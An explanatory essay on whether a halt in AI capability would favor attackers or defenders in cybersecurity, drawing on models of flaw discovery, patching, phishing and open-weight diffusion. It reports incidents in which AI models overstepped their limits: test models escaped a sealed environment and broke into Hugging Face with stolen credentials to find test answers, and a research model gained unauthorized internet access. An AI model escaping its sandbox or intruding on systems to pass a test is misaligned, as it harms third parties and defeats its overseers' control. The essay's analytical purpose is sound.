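# The offense-defense balance if AI capability stopped advancing

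## What would it mean for AI capability to stop advancing?

The offense-defense balance is how much money, time, skilled labor and computing power an attacker needs to succeed, relative to what a defender needs to prevent it. If a thief can open ordinary locks with a ten-dollar tool, and a lock that resists the tool costs a thousand dollars, the balance favors offense. New technology can move the balance in either direction. The effect of artificial intelligence is hard to judge because both sides can buy it. A model that can find a weakness in a bank's software for a criminal can also find it for the bank.

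A capability freeze is a state in which the best AI models no longer improve, for whatever reason, while existing models stay in use. Attackers and defenders would have more time to get used to those models than they do now, when stronger ones keep arriving. Defenders might then catch up by repairing old weaknesses faster than attackers could use them. Or attackers might stay ahead because the same tools became cheap enough to reach people who could never have mounted an attack before. The outcome could well differ between cybersecurity and biosecurity (protection against dangerous diseases, including deliberately spread ones), since a software company can rewrite a program overnight but nobody can change the human body that quickly.

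### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Companies that build frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly keep the parameters on computers they control. They sell access to the model and can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

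In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something the software's owner did not permit. A patch is the software maker's fix for a vulnerability, which protects users only once they install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a patch.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates most of these terms. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of two models, its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, in a sealed environment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models found a zero-day in a cache proxy (a program that fetches files from elsewhere and stores copies) and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They had inferred that Hugging Face,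 a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

Laboratories can order custom DNA or RNA from commercial suppliers instead of making it themselves. Synthesis screening means checking those orders, and the people who place them, before delivery.

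### Three kinds of freeze

AI progress could stop for several reasons, and the reason largely decides who ends up holding the best model.

One possibility is a technical plateau, in which developers keep trying to build stronger models and fail. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress would slow or plateau before 2030, for instance because data or energy runs short, but just as conceivable that it would continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A plateau would limit everyone, including governments and criminals. The leading companies would have the best models at first, but their rivals could keep improving, and eventually many organizations would have models about as good.

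AI capability would stop advancing only if all the methods of improving it stalled together, so it is easy to announce a plateau too early when one method slows. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed to growing evidence that pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, "may be hitting a wall". Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that models had kept improving, increasingly through techniques that developers apply after pretraining, and that more computing power for pretraining still helped too.

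Another possibility is an agreed halt, in which developers could build stronger models but governments or the companies themselves forbid it. Whoever led on the day of the agreement would keep the best model, and everyone else could catch up to that level but not pass it. This holds only if the agreement covers everyone able to compete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei has put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. On those figures, a halt among American companies alone would freeze the frontier for a year at most before Chinese projects began to advance it.

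"Pacing", a word AI companies used often in 2026, is weaker than a halt. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under pacing, attackers and defenders still get new tools, but less often.

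The last possibility is a release halt, in which companies keep training stronger models but don't release them. The best models are still improving, so this is a freeze only for people outside the companies. Access to a company's best model is limited to the company itself, anyone it chooses to admit (perhaps a government agency or a few trusted security teams), and anyone who steals the parameters. Small versions of this have already happened. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Governments can also force companies to restrict access. Nolan described how Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export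 controls. When officials judged that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, OpenAI had to postpone its general release and limit who could use which version.

These differences matter a great deal to a defender because they determine whether an attacker could have a stronger model. After a plateau, no stronger model exists. Under an agreed halt, an attacker might have one if somebody cheats. During a release halt, a stronger model does exist and an attacker could get it, so the public's safety depends on how well its owner guards it.

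### What would carry on

A freeze would fix the capability of the best model. It would leave a good deal else in motion, and most of the disagreement about who would win comes down to how fast these other things move:

- Copying would continue. Developers who trail the frontier would keep approaching it, and some of them publish their parameters. The diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and its appearing in a model anyone can obtain, would eventually run out for the last frontier model, unless an agreement also restricted copies.
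- Computing would get cheaper. An attacker who can afford ten attempts today could afford hundreds later with the same model, and a defender could scan more code for the same money.
- Users would get more out of the models they have. Elicitation is the general word for this: better tools, better instructions, fine-tuning (a round of further training on a narrow task) or more computing time. Bengio and colleagues attributed particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models use more computing power before giving a final answer. A frozen model could therefore do more a year into the freeze than on its first day.
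- Both sides would go on adopting AI. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Those figures count ordinary users, not hackers or security teams, but they suggest that much of the world has yet to put existing models to work.
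- Programmers, and models, would keep writing new software, which brings new vulnerabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic published research, which Nolan cited, showing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code that the company added to its own codebase. Defenders would not be draining a pool of fixed size.
- Governments and companies could build physical defenses, such as air filtration, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccine factories. These take years, and mostly need money and construction crews more than a better model.

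The third item makes a freeze harder to define. Fine-tuning an existing model for a week is elicitation, but retraining it for six months with a large share of a company's computers looks a lot like building a new one, so anyone drafting an agreed halt would have to say where the line falls. A plateau raises no such legal question, but an outside observer might not notice one if elicitation kept producing better results after the underlying models had stopped improving.

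### The level at which progress stops

The effect of a freeze on the offense-defense balance depends heavily on when it comes. Amodei argued in September 2026 that a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant cyberattacks. In his view, studying their risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei was writing about research into keeping AI under control, but his point also applies to the offense-defense balance. If capability had stopped in 2023, attackers would have gained fairly little from AI, and defenders would have had no useful automated help.

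In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By July, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems through a previously unknown flaw. It is harder to tell whether models have crossed the threshold in biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the models can give such help, they could still give it after a freeze, but better models would not add to it.

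The sensible baseline is the models that exist in December 2026, including open-weight models and whatever stronger systems the companies hold internally. That places the freeze after AI became able to find and exploit real vulnerabilities, but possibly before it could do much greater damage. In September Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and his company has a stake in how people see the technology. If it is roughly right, defenders would face very different problems after a freeze at the end of 2027 than after a freeze now.

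Capability is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A freeze would preserve whatever unevenness existed at the time. If the last models were better at breaking into systems than at repairing them, no later model would correct the imbalance, and defenders would have to make up the difference through elicitation and human work.

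### Why the question became practical in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed mainly to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", partly to develop security measures, but that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

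The signers did not call for an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They also agreed on little beyond the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. According to The Decoder's summary of his comment, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

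After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI to give "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This is close to a claim about the offense-defense balance, namely that defenders can catch up with a given level of capability if the next level comes late enough. There is a separate dispute over whether defenders would do better with a pause or with stronger models.

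Several companies slowed down briefly, one at a time. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On September 12, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and had resumed by October 24. Between that pause and the restart, six companies signed a White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices.

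Anthropic followed on November 30 by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later. It will also try waiting 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on improving later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

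No capability freeze has occurred. Each pause covered one company for only weeks, while its competitors kept working. Progress at the frontier was, if anything, speeding up. ABC News reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

All the evidence on what a freeze would do comes from a period when AI capability was advancing, which makes it hard to interpret. If break-ins doubled over six months of 2026, for example, the cause could be new models, wider use of old ones, or better tools built around the old ones. Only the last two causes would persist in a freeze. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the continued use of a single model after stronger ones have been released. Even that is a flawed guide, because defenders facing an old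 model can usually switch to a newer one, which they could not do in a freeze.

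## If both sides hold the same model, who gains in theory?

Giving attackers and defenders equal access to the same tool can still shift the balance between them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled what happens in ground invasions and the search for software flaws when both sides raise their spending together. In both cases, extra spending helped the attacker while spending was low and helped the defender once it was high enough.

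In an invasion, if the defender can fortify only half its border, the attacker can go around the fortifications. If both armies double in size, the defender can fortify the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France was in the first situation in 1940. Germany's plan depended on the Maginot Line, France's chain of eastern fortifications, not extending along the Belgian border, and cost was a significant reason it didn't. With twice the resources on both sides, France would plausibly have done better.

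### The software-flaw model

In the software version, an attacker and a defender search the same program for flaws. "The defender" here means everyone who wants those flaws patched. If the attacker finds a flaw the defender has missed, the attacker has a zero-day. If both find it, the defender patches it and the attacker gains nothing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions. What one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds, no new flaws appear during the search, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. Let N be the number of flaws, and let A and D be the attacker's and defender's effort, in units that each turn up one flaw on average. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

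E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If a program has ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker expects 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 zero-days. This rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten.

The formula also gives how much an attacker must spend relative to the defender, which is how Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance. If the defender spends one unit, the attacker must spend about 1.1 to find one zero-day on average. If the defender spends five, the attacker needs only two, or 40 cents for each of the defender's dollars. If the defender spends nine, the attacker needs ten. Beyond that, no amount of searching yields a full zero-day on average.

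Many attackers need only one way in, so the chance of having at least one zero-day can be a more useful measure than the average number of zero-days. Suppose a program has n flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently. The attacker can use a flaw if they find it and the defender does not, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that at least one of the n flaws is usable is therefore 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^n.

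| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attack succeeds (10 flaws) | Attack succeeds (100 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9.5% |

If a program has ten flaws, a defender who goes from finding one in ten to finding nine in ten gains nothing if the attacker improves by the same amount. The defender benefits only once both sides find almost every flaw, and that point comes later in a bigger program with more flaws. With 100 flaws, both sides have to find 99.9% of them before the attacker's chance of success falls below one in ten.

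Some contests never reach that stage. Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. In software terms, a patch must close the flaw, the defender must eventually be able to find every flaw, the attacker must know of some unpatched flaws before then, and an attack must fail if every route fails. Missile defense probably breaks the second condition, eventual full coverage, because interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting and both sides fire equal numbers, about one missile in ten gets through, so an attacker who fires a thousand lands about a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, and biology fits the software model poorly, partly because nobody can patch a human body.

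### What a freeze does to the search

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better discovery tool as if both sides had increased their investment. On that reading, AI has been moving both sides to the right along the curve. Finding serious flaws used to require scarce experts, so each side searched only a small part of an enormous amount of code, and seldom the same part. This sparse search favors the attacker, because the defender is unlikely to have already found the same flaw. Older automation such as fuzzing, which floods a program with odd inputs until something crashes, works well on only some code. A language model can read almost any source code, and a defender can run many copies at once. That makes dense search possible, in which the defender covers nearly the whole program and leaves the attacker few places to look.

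If AI capability stops advancing, a model with fixed tools can recognize only certain flaws in a program (the findable ones), and anyone relying on that model will miss the rest. The defender then only has to remove the findable flaws, plus any that human experts could find without help, instead of making the program perfect. While capability is advancing, each new model makes more flaws findable, so a defender who has just finished removing them has to start again.

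A single run will miss some flaws because a model's results vary from run to run. Suppose each run has an independent 30% chance of finding each findable flaw. Ten runs would find 97% of them and thirteen would find 99%. For a program with ten such flaws, if both sides make the same number of runs, the chance that the attacker holds a zero-day, meaning a flaw it has found and the defender has missed, is 91% after one run, 94% after two, 78% after five, 24% after ten and 9% after thirteen. As computing gets cheaper, both sides can afford more runs, and the defender eventually gains the advantage. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out time, so it can't show how long the attacker would be likely to hold a zero-day.

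### Are there finitely many flaws to find?

The optimistic case assumes that the search for vulnerabilities eventually ends. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, believes it does. "The defects are finite", he wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* in April 2026, after a scan with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Holley argues that attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of an expert's time looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed, while defenders could not do that everywhere. If a model can find whatever an expert can find, discovering a flaw no longer takes months of expert time, and the attackers' advantage shrinks.

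Holley also said that the Firefox team had come across no category of flaw that humans could find and the model could not, and that an elite human researcher could have found everything the model did. The second point is more relevant to a freeze, because it is some evidence against there being deeper flaws that only a stronger model, or much better use of this one, would find. Holley's explanation is that people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about it, which limits how strange its flaws can be.

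This evidence comes from one carefully maintained browser and one early evaluation. Even finding nearly all of a program's flaws may not be enough to protect it. In the simple model, if a program has 271 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker still has a 93% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

The argument is much older than these models. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* recalls that Dan Geer, of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, asked whether the vulnerabilities in software can be counted like frogs in a pond. MTS concluded that the supply is limited, although some people took Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, as a sign that it is endless. MTS reasoned that an endless supply should have produced a thousand such bugs, but the model found one old vulnerability in OpenBSD and a few hundred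 in Firefox, as you'd expect if each one were harder to find than the last. That is reasonable but far from decisive, because the number of flaws found also depends on how long the search ran, and a single scan is weak evidence of how quickly the yield falls off.

Lohn and Jackson (2022) explained in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* that the thing to measure is how fast the yield falls. Earlier studies had found that both people and machines discover vulnerabilities at a rate that follows a power law, roughly a/t^b, where t is the time spent searching, a sets how fast discoveries come at the start, and b sets how quickly that rate falls.

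The outcome depends on whether the exponent b is above or below one. For basic fuzzing it is between two and four. With an exponent of three, a search that starts at t = 1 has made 99% of the discoveries it will ever make by t = 10. Running it faster only finishes it sooner, perhaps before the software ships. For a large group of people who search separately and pool their results, the exponent is about 0.4, and the total grows without limit, by about 52% with each doubling of search time. The formula must eventually fail because any real program has a finite number of lines, but the defender might never reach that point. Lohn and Jackson concluded that tools that only speed up discovery should help defense, while more creative tools that keep finding new kinds of flaw might do more harm than good.

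Nobody has established the exponent for a frozen model. Language models read code somewhat as people do, which suggests a low one. But the 0.4 figure comes from many people with different training and habits, and a thousand copies of one model probably vary less than a thousand people do. A direct test would be to keep running the same model on a program after its maintainers have fixed everything the model reported, and measure how quickly new reports decline.

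The historical evidence on whether finding flaws uses them up is mixed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla traced when 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database had entered the code and when they were reported. If the supply were shrinking, reports about a given program should have declined as it aged. He found no clear decline in the four operating systems he studied closely, including Windows NT 4.0. The reading of the whole dataset most favorable to depletion gave vulnerabilities a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data could not rule out no depletion at all.

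Rescorla warned that the data was poor. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment assembled a smaller but cleaner set by tracing each known vulnerability in OpenBSD 2.2 through the archive of changes to its code. Two statistical models that fitted the data implied that the supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking. An update the following year, with more data, still found a decline, but it began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. OpenBSD's developers audited their code unusually thoroughly, so it is close to a best case for depleting vulnerabilities by human effort. An AI model that searches far more code for the same money might finish in months what took those developers years, but only if the rate at which it finds new vulnerabilities falls fast enough.

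### When both sides find the same flaw

The least realistic assumption in the software model is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Two people running the same model on the same code will often find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected highly optimized tools to produce this overlap and calculated that it would favor the defender. In the simple version, if each side independently finds half of ten flaws, the attacker has a 94% chance of holding a zero-day. If the defender also finds 90% of whatever the attacker finds, that chance drops to 40%.

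Even before AI, researchers sometimes found the same flaw independently. Ozment found that of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited a reporter in its 2002 to 2004 security bulletins, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent reporters. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only people who reported a flaw before Microsoft finished the patch.

With AI the overlap appears to be much greater, although nobody has published a comparable percentage. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained that AI reports had made the project's security list almost unmanageable. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* attributed this to researchers running the same AI tools on the same code. New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, described bugs that several researchers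 find at once, "often on the same day". These researchers want credit for their reports, whereas a criminal would try to avoid the overlap, for instance by pointing the model at obscure components that few researchers examine. Attackers and defenders therefore probably overlap less than researchers do with each other.

By July 2026 Rescorla also expected attackers and defenders to find mostly the same flaws, and thought this would help attackers. In a working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) replied to Holley that attackers have similar tools and may use the flaws before defenders can deploy patches. Rescorla doesn't think Mozilla's experience answers this, because Mozilla had early access to the model. Defects may be finite and defenders may eventually remove them, but attackers are likely to outpace defenders in the short term.

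The two positions differ over what happens to a flaw once both sides know about it. Garfinkel and Dafoe count it as a gain for the defender, but on a real computer attackers can still use the flaw until somebody installs the patch. Finding the same flaws as the attacker is the best outcome for a defender if patches arrive instantly, but if they take months, attackers know about the flaw for all of that time.

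Overlap also changes the answer to a question that Rescorla had asked in 2005, which is whether defenders should publish a flaw at all. Publishing a fix tells attackers where the flaw is, and they then break into computers whose owners have not installed it. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has probability p_r. In that case the attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and the public break-ins follow once word gets out. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

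p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret phase does half as much damage as the public one, publishing a flaw is the better choice only when p_r is above two-thirds. At Ozment's 7.7%, the secret phase would have to do twelve times as much damage as the public one. Rescorla's doubts about hunting for flaws were based on a low p_r. If everyone's model finds the same flaw within days, p_r is close to one, and publishing is nearly always better than leaving the flaw alone. But publishing still does C_pub of damage each time, and the amount depends on how quickly people install fixes.

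### The race to patch

Lohn and Jackson modeled this part of the contest, using measurements from before the current generation of AI. About 80% of vulnerabilities had a patch by the day they became public, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. Installation was the slow step; after 100 days, only about half of all machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities.

They then sped up each step in turn to see which mattered:

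- Writing patches instantly would cut the peak share of exposed computers by only about 13%, and the share still exposed on day 100 by about 20%.
- Installing patches five times faster would cut the peak by about 25% and have a far larger effect by day 100. (Lohn and Jackson give that reduction as 400 percent, which cannot be a literal decrease and presumably means that exposure falls several-fold.)
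- Writing exploits instantly, with nothing else changed, would leave 60% more computers exposed on day 100.
- Writing both patches and exploits instantly would still leave 30% more exposed than without either technology.

The last result matters most for a freeze because it describes two sides with equally good tools. Both write their code instantly, and the attacker still gains. An exploit only has to work on the attacker's target, but a patch must not break the systems it is installed on, so administrators test it and wait before installing it. Lohn and Jackson called their models highly uncertain, and the installation figures were already improving when they wrote, but the asymmetry does not depend on the exact numbers. A frozen model that writes good patches and exploits speeds up the attacker's slowest step in this race, which is writing the exploit, but not the defender's, which is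 getting the patch installed.

A freeze does give the defender time. For any single flaw, slow installation delays the benefit of a patch but doesn't cancel it. If no new flaws appeared, owners would eventually patch their computers or throw them away, and attackers would have fewer and fewer flaws to exploit.

### Old flaws and new ones

But new flaws do appear. Assuming otherwise is harmless over a short search but much less so over a freeze of several years. Garfinkel and Dafoe's favorable long-run forecast required defenders to find the great majority of flaws in their systems faster than new ones arrived. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model also covers only a single round of conflict. They guessed that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern but had not examined this in depth.

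Invented numbers can illustrate how old and new flaws differ. Suppose that a collection of widely used programs contains 3,000 old findable flaws and that defenders remove half of the remaining ones every six months. Suppose also that updates add 100 new findable flaws a month, and that it takes two months to find and fix each one and install the patch. At any time, 100 × 2 = 200 new flaws are then open. After a year, 950 flaws are open, 750 of them old. After three years, about 247 are open, only 47 of them old. From then on, cleaning up old code barely lowers the total, which stays near 200 for as long as the freeze lasts.

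The floor falls to 20 if developers scan new code before release and catch 90% of the findable flaws. Cutting the exposure time from two months to one week would bring it down to about 23. If AI tools double the amount of new code and nothing else improves, it rises to 400. Holley's post warns that heavy use of AI in programming could also produce software too complicated for people to understand, with bugs that grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

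Checking code before release works well when both sides have the same frozen model. A developer can run that model on code the attacker hasn't seen yet and fix the flaws it finds without alerting anyone or making users install an emergency patch. This is impossible for old software, since every fix reveals a flaw in programs that are already running.

### Attacks that need no new flaw

All of these calculations concern undiscovered or unpatched flaws, and most break-ins do not require one. MTS, drawing on an interview with Zack Korman, said that a company is more likely to be harmed by a fake "new document shared with you" email than by a zero-day. There is no finite stock of these human weaknesses for defenders to eliminate, because a company that trains its staff this year may hire new people next year who also need training.

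Lohn and Jackson's phishing model describes a different limit on the attacker. Phishing means using a fraudulent message to trick someone into giving an attacker access. Each extra message makes it more likely that an employee clicks, but also that somebody notices and raises the alarm. With ordinary messages, which 3% of recipients click, the attacker does best by sending 26, for a 28% chance of getting in undetected. If AI makes the messages as persuasive as ones a human has tailored to each victim, 30% click, and the attacker does best by sending nine, for an 84% chance. If automatic detection also improves, from catching 1% of messages to 25%, the attacker does best by sending only two, and the chance falls back to 28%.

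In this example, equal progress on both sides roughly cancels out for an organization that skilled attackers already targeted. Organizations that were never worth an attacker's time end up worse off, because good messages now take so little effort that attackers can send them to everyone. This would continue in a freeze as attackers moved on to smaller targets.

### The assumptions that decide the result

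The calculations so far mostly assume that both sides search equally hard, but small differences in effort change the result a lot. With ten flaws, an attacker who finds 90% of them against a defender who finds 50% has a 99.7% chance of having a zero-day. If those rates are reversed, the chance falls to 40%, and if the defender then finds 99%, it falls to 5%. Defenders have some natural advantages because they can scan code before release and pool what they find, and one fix from a software maker serves all its users. But they have to cover every program, while an attacker can put all its effort into one. Abandoned software has no defender, so the attacker's chance there depends only on the attacker's effort, and a freeze does not lower it.

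The assumption that fixes are installed promptly separates Holley's conclusion from Rescorla's. In the model of flaw discovery, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. This is nearly true for a browser that updates itself, but false for an industrial controller that nobody has updated in ten years. A thorough search by the defender could even make the controller less safe, because publishing the flaws would show attackers how to get in.

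The optimistic case also requires that better elicitation stop making more flaws findable. Rescorla wrote that even if models stopped advancing today, "we are nowhere near finished exploring the new capabilities that current models offer". Each better way of using an old model to search code may reveal flaws that earlier scans missed, and whichever side has the method first can use it before the other catches up. Such improvements might become rarer as people run out of good ideas, in which case the optimistic case would still eventually hold. If they instead kept making another 20 old flaws findable each month, and each again stayed open for two months, there would be 40 open flaws at any time in addition to the 200 from new code.

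## Would attack capability keep spreading after the frontier stopped?

The calculations above assumed that attackers and defenders had the same model from the start. In a real freeze they would not at first, because the strongest models run on the computers of a few companies that choose their customers. That restriction would matter less each month as trailing developers published comparable models, tasks became cheaper to run and users got more out of old models.

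### Why old capabilities get cheaper

The basic theory predates any model that could carry out a serious attack. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treated a model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on computing power for training. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

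The biggest spenders normally stay ahead, because the improvements that let a small developer reach last year's level also let a large one go beyond it. Pilz and colleagues noted that if performance has a ceiling, however, a leader near it gains little from further efficiency, and smaller developers catch up. A freeze would create the same situation by capping every developer's performance.

Their examples show how quickly costs can fall. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both rates held for a language model of fixed capability, which nobody has shown, the cost of training it would halve about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million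 to train at the start of a freeze would cost about $8 million after two years and under $200,000 after five. The developer would still need good data and skilled researchers.

An algorithm that makes an existing capability cheaper to build usually also lets a rich developer build a more capable model. This is a problem particularly for an agreed halt, which would have to stop a growing number of organizations from doing so.

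Most attackers would never train a model themselves. They only need one capable developer to publish its parameters.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the diffusion lag by finding the closed model that scored about as well as the best open-weight one, then comparing dates. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), did this for hacking skill. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025.

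AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. AISI also tested models in simulated company networks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which is the source of the seven-month figure. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), based on separate testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched the model's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6.

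The research group Epoch AI made its estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index that combines several cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). It warns that some scores rest on only a few tests.

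Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had published the parameters on August 28. Counting back from that date gives a lag of four to six months. The August date is the relevant one for a freeze, because defenders lose exclusive use of a capability on the day anyone can download a model that has it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared newer open-weight models with the closed frontier on general ability rather than hacking skill. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1. Raschka's earlier examples, which go back to 2024, were also mostly two to six months behind. There is less evidence on how well the newer models hack. In BB Arena, an independent test in which models attack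 100 practice websites and programming interfaces without seeing the source code, Kimi K3.1 Pro had solved 12 by late November. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 12, and the leader, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. The test had no result for Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5.2, so it does not measure the distance to the frontier.

The lag also varies widely by skill, so a single number can't describe it well. ExploitBench, which Epoch AI attributes to Carnegie Mellon researchers, tests whether a model can turn a known, patched flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs a website's code. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides each attack into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker likes, so a model can earn partial credit. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that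 Claude Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 stages without human hints and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30. They were the only models tested that got as far as running commands of their choice.

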